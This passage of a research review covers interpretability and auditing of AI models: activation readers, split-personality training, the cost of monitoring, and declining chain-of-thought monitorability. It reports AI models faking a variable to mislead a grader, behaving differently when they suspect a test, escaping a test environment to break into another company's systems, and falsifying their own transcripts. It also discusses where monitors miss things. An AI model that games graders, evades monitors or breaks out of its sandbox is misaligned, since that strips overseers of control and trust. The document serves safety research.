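A more capable agent might use the same evidence better. The helper models made the black-box tools more useful by writing varied prompts and running them automatically, though most of the gains came on models that had learned from documents. White-box tools may also improve with better support. Sheshadri and colleagues had already filtered the SAE and oracle outputs several times to make them usable.

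### Planted secrets may be too easy to read

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, report one of the clearest wins for internals, and then explain why it may be misleading. They ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and calculated

δ(j) = average of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)],

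where h(j) is the activation at token j in the middle layer. They did this for each of the first five tokens. They then converted the differences into words and added them to the model's activations while it wrote. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "Culinary", and it slipped cake recipes into its answers to unrelated requests.

An agent running on GPT-5 used readouts from the internals of 33 fine-tuned models to work out what each had learned. It identified at least the broad topic for 82% of them from the readouts alone, and for 91% when it could also ask the models five questions. With 50 questions and no access to internals, it did so for 39%.

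Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time, even on unrelated text. When they removed this constant shift, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Mixing unrelated text into narrow training data also weakened the traces it left. When half the data was unrelated, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the broad topic. In one small model, the mixing also made the model learn the planted false facts less well, which may partly explain why the traces were weaker.

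The secret-word models had the same problem. In an early draft of the October study, Cywiński and colleagues hadn't mixed in unrelated conversations, and white-box methods looked unrealistically good. For the later version, they added ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data.

This objection weakens the results that favour internals, but it doesn't explain why internals did worse in other experiments. The planted behaviours in AuditBench should have made white-box tools look good, yet black-box tools still did better. Planted secrets may also make questioning look more effective than it is. Models that had learned from documents were especially easy to expose by having them continue raw text, which resembles their training. A model that had developed its own reasons to hide something might also resist a prefilled answer better than these models did, but none of the experiments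 with planted secrets tests that.

### Faults that nobody planted

This objection doesn't apply to the language-switching case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, because the fault arose in ordinary training. Researchers used the NLA's descriptions to find the half-translated training examples that caused it.

To check the reading, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted mentions of languages in the NLA's descriptions for five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they also replaced "vodka" in the user's message with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

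This is good evidence that internals can speed up a real audit, because the descriptions suggested what to look for in an enormous training set. But no second team investigated without the NLA, so we don't know how much time it saved. The fault was also visible in the model's replies, so the NLA helped explain a known problem rather than discover a hidden one.

NLAs also helped the researchers investigate a maths problem on which Opus 4.6 kept writing 48 although its own working gave 24. They had already suspected that the model had memorised wrongly labelled problems. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. A person reading the code could have spotted the false variable, but not the model's reason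 for adding it.

Researchers can also use a model's internals to change the conditions of a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 tempting scenarios but suspected a test in over 80% of them. When researchers steered its activations away from this suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8–9% of cases in some settings. Steering in random directions had no such effect. The steered model still did no worse than its predecessor, but the ordinary test had made it look safer than it might be in real use.

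Ordinary auditing can work well when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's auditing procedure on three models trained to sabotage the company openly and two harmless ones. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

### Training a second personality to disclose

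An auditor could also train the model to report on itself. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of extra weights to the model. The model first answers as usual with these weights off. The auditor then switches them on and asks the model to review its answer. With the weights on, the model takes on an "honest persona" and writes a review that ends with a pass or a fail. The user never receives the review, and the extra weights can't affect the original answer.

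Training the persona on an outsider's judgements could produce a human simulator, which reports only what a person could conclude from the visible answer. To avoid this, Dietz and colleagues gave the model each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encouraged bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews and had access to which instructions produced each answer, so the reviews were more accurate than anyone could have made them from the answers alone.

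The method was tested on an open copy of the model with the fictional Oxford biases. The model had exploited a bias in half of the test answers.

| Reviewer | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the extra training | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona, extra weights on while rereading | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona, extra weights off while rereading | 78.0% | 91.5% |

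The persona often named the Oxford study or the particular bias, though neither appeared in its training data. It did equally well overall after training on the compromised model's own answers, with all topics related to reward hacking excluded. When Dietz and colleagues gave it an empty conversation and asked it about itself, it often listed its biases.

We can't compare the 96.6% directly with the NLA's 12–15%, because the persona judged one answer at a time and was told to look for misconduct, while the NLA agents had to discover the motive in an open investigation. If only one answer in 100 exploited a bias, the persona would flag about 97 of 10,000 answers correctly and 465 wrongly, so only about one flag in six would be right.

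The persona may also identify the biases without using the model's original activations, because it shares the model's weights and could recognise a bias in the finished text. In the version with the best balance of results, the extra weights were on while the persona reread the conversation, which changed the activations. The alternative in the table left the activations unchanged but was less accurate.

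On Qwen3-14B, the persona was more accurate than linear probes on unfamiliar topics (90.6% versus 81.0%). It was very poor at detecting invented statistics unless its training had covered them, perhaps because a model may not represent an invented number as false. An automated attacker targeting the review directly needed about four attempts on average to get a harmful answer past it. Adding one sentence to the review request stopped such attacks on one model but not on another.

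This method teaches a model to report problems that its trainers can already verify, so we need more evidence that it works on problems they can't verify. Dietz and colleagues suggest testing it on models that fake good behaviour during training.

### Internals in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, the investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report, and Henry found that they don't appear in OpenAI's report either.

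Someone may still have examined the internals, but doing so would have been difficult. Without a recording of the activations, investigators have to run the model again to obtain them. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

OpenAI believes that its system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If OpenAI is right, reading the agents' text would have been fast enough. However, the agents had looked for ways to edit their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Such tampering could mislead investigators who rely on text.

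Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found by reviewing transcripts, in which Claude models broke into real systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an AI search of 141,000 transcripts initially missed a fourth case. Anthropic later extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

Anthropic examined the models' internals when it tried to explain what had happened. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says the July diagnosis relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. For the September assessment, Anthropic reran parts of the transcripts, used probes and analysed activations. It then acknowledged that it shouldn't have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's statements alone.

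## Whether there is enough computation, labour and calendar time

Anthropic read its models' activations only after the models' cybersecurity incidents, when it knew which transcripts to examine. An overseer who wants to catch an incident as it happens has to read activations from far more conversations, because nobody knows in advance which one will matter. How much the overseer can read depends mainly on the tool used, since an NLA takes nearly a billion times as much computation per activation as a linear probe.

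### Building a reader and running it

Training a reader is fairly cheap for a mid-sized model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA for Google's Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, in 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 per chip-hour, excluding the warm start that preceded reinforcement learning. The fraction of variance explained rose from 0.38 to 0.71 during those 1.5 days.

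The researchers warn that the whole process may take too much time and compute for the largest models. If the compute needed grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21,000 chip-hours. That would take nearly two months on sixteen chips. A developer with 1,000 chips could finish in about a day if the work divided perfectly, but an outside auditor with a week and a small budget probably couldn't finish in time.

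Developers can also start training an NLA early, so it could be ready before the audit begins. An NLA seems to work on closely related versions of a model, so Anthropic usually trains its own on early versions of Claude.

Running an NLA is the bigger problem because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every position in a 100,000-token transcript therefore takes 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every position impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and production audits often involve longer ones. Describing only 50 positions takes 25,000 tokens.

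The table gives rough estimates of the computation needed for a model the size of Llama-2 7B, which performs about seven billion multiplications per token. The estimates are based on an SAE with 131,000 features, like Google DeepMind's, and an activation oracle that processes 50 tokens of question and answer.

| Reader | Multiplications per activation | Compared with the model's own work on one token |
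|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 4,096 | Less than a millionth |
| J-lens or J++ lens | About 150 million | 2% |
| SAE | About 540 million | 8% |
| Activation oracle | About 350 billion | 50 times as much |
| NLA | About 3.5 trillion | 500 times as much |

Published comparisons agree with this ranking, including the 2025 test in which probes for high-stakes conversations reduced computation by a factor of up to a million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running an NLA on every token a model produces during a large training run is infeasible, but that SAEs or linear probes might scale that far. With most SAE designs, an overseer interested in a single feature can calculate its score alone, which takes no more computation than a probe.

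An overseer could run a thousand probes on every token using less than 0.1% of the model's own computation. The overseer would run short of labour first, because people have to collect examples to train each probe and investigate the alarms. If each of the thousand probes wrongly flagged one honest transcript in 1,000, independently of the others, about 63% of honest transcripts would set off at least one alarm.

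### What 50 readings can miss

An overseer who uses an NLA has to choose which positions to read. If the important passage fills a fraction f of the transcript, the chance that at least one of n random positions falls inside it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For a passage that fills 1% of the text, 50 positions give a chance of only about 39%.

| Share of the transcript | 50 positions | 300 positions | 3,000 positions |
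|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| Text the NLA has to write | 25,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens | 1.5 million tokens |

Evenly spaced positions work better than random ones when the passage is continuous. In a 100,000-token transcript, a passage that fills 1% of the text is 1,000 tokens long, so reading every 1,000th token is certain to land in it once. That takes 100 readings, whereas 300 random readings can still miss it.

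A reading inside the passage helps only if its description mentions what is there. If this happens with probability r for each such reading, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − fr)ⁿ. With f at 1% and r at 20%, 50 readings give only about a 10% chance of success.

Both problems seem to have affected the blackmail test, where the NLA missed the model's suspicion even though the model had written it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly blame the sampling, but even the descriptions right beside the written remark omitted the suspicion, so more readings would have helped less than one would expect from the table. A monitor that read the text would have found the remark with much less computation.

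Reading one well-chosen position can reveal more than reading many random ones. In the audit of the model with the fictional Oxford biases, the researchers tried the NLA on nine prompts, reading only the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The descriptions referred to reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" Nine descriptions take about 4,500 tokens. But the researchers chose that marker because earlier work had often found the relevant features there, and an auditor looking for an unfamiliar secret wouldn't have that advantage.

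Another option is to run a probe on every token and use the NLA only on the tokens it flags. On a 100,000-token transcript, the probe would need about 400 million multiplications, far fewer than the model uses for a single token. If it flagged 100 positions, the NLA would write 50,000 tokens instead of 50 million. This would miss anything the probe missed, so it would be worth running the NLA on some random positions as well.

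Even 50 NLA readings per transcript are too many for a large archive. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts after its incidents, and an NLA would have needed to generate about 12 trillion tokens to describe 50 positions in each. For now, NLAs are practical only for transcripts already selected by other means.

### Amodei's target for 2027

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a company goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years researchers will have something like an MRI scanner for AI, which could reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced systems.

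Amodei's prediction implies that the scanner would arrive between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, years earlier. The essay therefore describes a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence. It argues that US export controls on chips could create a lead of one or two years over China, and that developers could use part of that time for interpretability. It says the race isn't all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability makes some problems easier to find.

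As of early December 2026, Anthropic has not met the goal. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Results are no better on AuditBench, where agents with white-box tools found the hidden behaviour planted in a model less than half the time on average, even in the models easiest to audit. A more capable agent might have done better.

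If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic has about 13 months left. It would be hard to tell whether it had succeeded, because the essay doesn't define "reliably" or "most". Researchers can calculate the share of planted faults they find, but nobody knows how many faults an ordinary model has, so Anthropic could detect nearly every planted fault and still miss most of the real ones.

The essay also reports that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the catalogue of Sonnet's concepts was about 3% complete or less.

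### Models are writing down less of their reasoning

A missed deadline would matter less if overseers could keep relying on what models write. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well we can tell, from actions, outputs and any other available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning has been some of the most useful evidence, because a model working on a hard problem often had to write out its steps.

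In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what their written reasoning contained. This made the outlook fairly good, because a model with little control over its reasoning will find it hard to keep a plan out of it. Two months later, AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, based partly on 25 interviews with experts. It warned that models could become harder to audit before release, to monitor in use and to investigate after an incident.

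AISI has since tracked these changes in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One measure is how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

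The change matters because a plan too complicated for a model to work out silently should leave some trace in its writing. As models become able to work out more complicated plans silently, more plans could leave no such trace. Maths problems are only a rough guide to which plans a model can work out silently, since planning a deception may be easier or harder than solving a maths problem that takes a student the same time.

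In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models that predict text better after their basic training also reason better without writing anything down. Some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers can't easily avoid this problem, because much of a model's added capability comes from better text prediction.

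Anthropic has found the same trend. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Lindsey also mentions OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

These tests mostly measure what models can do, which may differ from what they usually do. AISI told the models to leave certain things out of their reasoning, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI's report gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Recent models had difficulty keeping these things out over tens of thousands of words. Written reasoning is still worth reading, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says other methods can't yet fully replace it.

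Reasoning that a model doesn't write out still has to pass through its activations, so a method that reads the activations could in principle recover it. Henry makes a similar point about models that behave differently when watched. Such behaviour defeats a behavioural test, but it doesn't obviously defeat a method that reads what the model is computing.

The trend also makes readers harder to build, because researchers have used written reasoning both to test lie detectors and to write training questions for activation oracles. If models write down less of their reasoning, researchers will have fewer such examples. That is a reason to collect them from current models soon, although readers trained on them may not work on later models.

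### Which research should come first

Researchers who think time is short disagree about how to use it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but it changed direction in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team was disappointed with its progress towards that goal. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models acting as agents in complex environments with long chains of reasoning.

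The team now tests its work on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and can be measured on current models. For example, researchers might try to find a planted motive, or predict which change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. They start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or training a probe, and develop something new only if those fail. They also try to spend no more than about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a task that could confirm what they think they have learned.

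They learned this partly from SAEs, which took up much of their time in 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt activations with a given number of features, but in hindsight they couldn't tell what a better score meant. They learned much more from practical tests, such as detecting harmful requests. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them another example. The most effective way to reduce the model's suspicion of tests was to steer it along a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work by many researchers.

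Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception.

The team particularly values work that would pay off if AGI arrived within two to five years, because it thinks those are the most important scenarios to influence. But it would want frequent tests even if AGI were 20 years away, since it expects research with quick feedback to progress faster. It doesn't want everyone to stop trying to explain whole networks, and calls this "one bet among several".

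A shortage of people doesn't seem to be the main reason progress has been slow. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for it is probably dead.

One commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that asking how research will pay off steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI. The historical examples show that curiosity sometimes leads to great discoveries, but not that it would do so within a few years.

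*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the more specific objection that methods using internals need extra resources, but researchers compare them with black-box methods that don't. The work that survives is then the work that scored well, which may not be the work that helped anyone understand the model. An auditor with a deadline should still use whatever works best today. But AISI and OpenAI expect black-box methods to weaken, so a method that does worse than reading the transcript now might do better in a few years. Proxy tasks could allow for this by including models that solve the problem without writing down their reasoning.

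Anthropic's team changed its priorities a year after DeepMind's. Its main aim had been to break networks into understandable parts and describe how they work together, but a complete account has proved difficult. Lindsey says the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misbehaviour that models don't put into words, and to find the causes when something goes wrong. Recent incidents have increased the demand for both. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

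Christiano, who leads ARC, argues for starting on new approaches now. If existing methods fail, delaying further AI development will probably add only months or years. According to *Returning to ARC*, people would be dealing with immediate threats during that time and would have little attention left for ambitious projects. Suppose the methods fail in four years and governments then delay further development by one year. A team that starts now would have five years to work instead of one. Starting early matters most for theory, because researchers can work on it before the dangerous models exist.

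Christiano doubts one possible reason for waiting, that the failure would reveal what to work on. He thinks a model that hacks into Hugging Face to get a better score could be doing much the same thing as a more capable model that tries to take over a government, so watching the second might teach researchers little new. He also thinks his 2016 description of future AI still fits the systems of 2026, and he expects the remaining changes before broadly superhuman AI to be smaller.

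Christiano's own estimates provide the best argument against his priority. He thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle keep working until AI is broadly superhuman. In that case, the danger would be that developers apply them badly, and practical work on monitoring and audits would help more than a new theory. Christiano accepts this as one of the main arguments against a project like ARC's. He also thinks most alignment research should aim at scientific understanding, and only a little at fundamentally new methods.

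DeepMind's team leaves room for ambitious projects, Anthropic's is continuing some basic science, and ARC expects to learn fairly soon if its plan is failing. They differ mainly on how much effort should go into work that may produce nothing useful for several years. Giving that work a small share of the effort seems justified, because a practical team can change direction within months, while a theory that nobody has started may need more time than any delay could provide.

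### AI systems as interpretability researchers

All these schedules would change if AI systems could do the research themselves. Language models already label SAE features, write training questions for oracles and grade the results, and agents can carry out whole audits. Nanda and colleagues count this among the field's real successes. ARC's researchers also use AI extensively, and *Returning to ARC* advertises a job automating as much of the organisation's work as possible.

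tsogt's blog post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (29 November 2026) argues for taking automated interpretability much further. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If the hypothesis holds, a weaker model could interpret a stronger one, which would be very useful for safety because an overseer may have more reason to trust the weaker model. But the weaker model might lack the stronger one's most advanced concepts, which would also be the hardest for people to check.

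AI speeds up research less if people still have to check the results. Suppose checking takes two months of a ten-month project. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take two months, a fivefold speedup. Christiano expects checking to be a serious limit. He worries that AI systems' strategic and conceptual work may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term, and that people may not understand AI solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust them. Even very competent systems may have trouble dividing the work into parts they can do in parallel.

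AI can also take over some of the checking, so a small amount of human work can support a much larger number of automatic judgements. In the NLA study, a language model graded the auditing agents' reports. Two of the researchers first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the model's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs. They then kept the instructions unchanged and used the grader on every run.

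But the researchers could tell which reports were right because they knew which motive they had planted. Auditors of a new model don't have that answer. Suppose a team of agents produces 1,000 reports of possible faults, 100 of which are correct, and a person needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all would take 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. An automatic grader that passed 90% of the correct reports and 10% of the wrong ones would leave 180, which a person could check in nine weeks. It would also discard ten correct reports, and the auditors wouldn't know which ones.

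Automatic scores can also measure the wrong thing. NLA training gives every description an exact score. As that score improved, false claims stayed about as common in one study and became more common in another. An AI system running thousands of such experiments might therefore raise the score a lot without making the descriptions more truthful.

Training AI researchers on human approval would bring back the original problem, because they might learn to produce findings that convince people, just as a human simulator gives the answers people expect. This matters less when people can test the findings. For example, ARC can check a faster method of estimating a network's average output against billions of samples. But if an AI researcher reports that the predictor in the vault represents the diamond as safe, people may have only the researcher's explanation to judge by.
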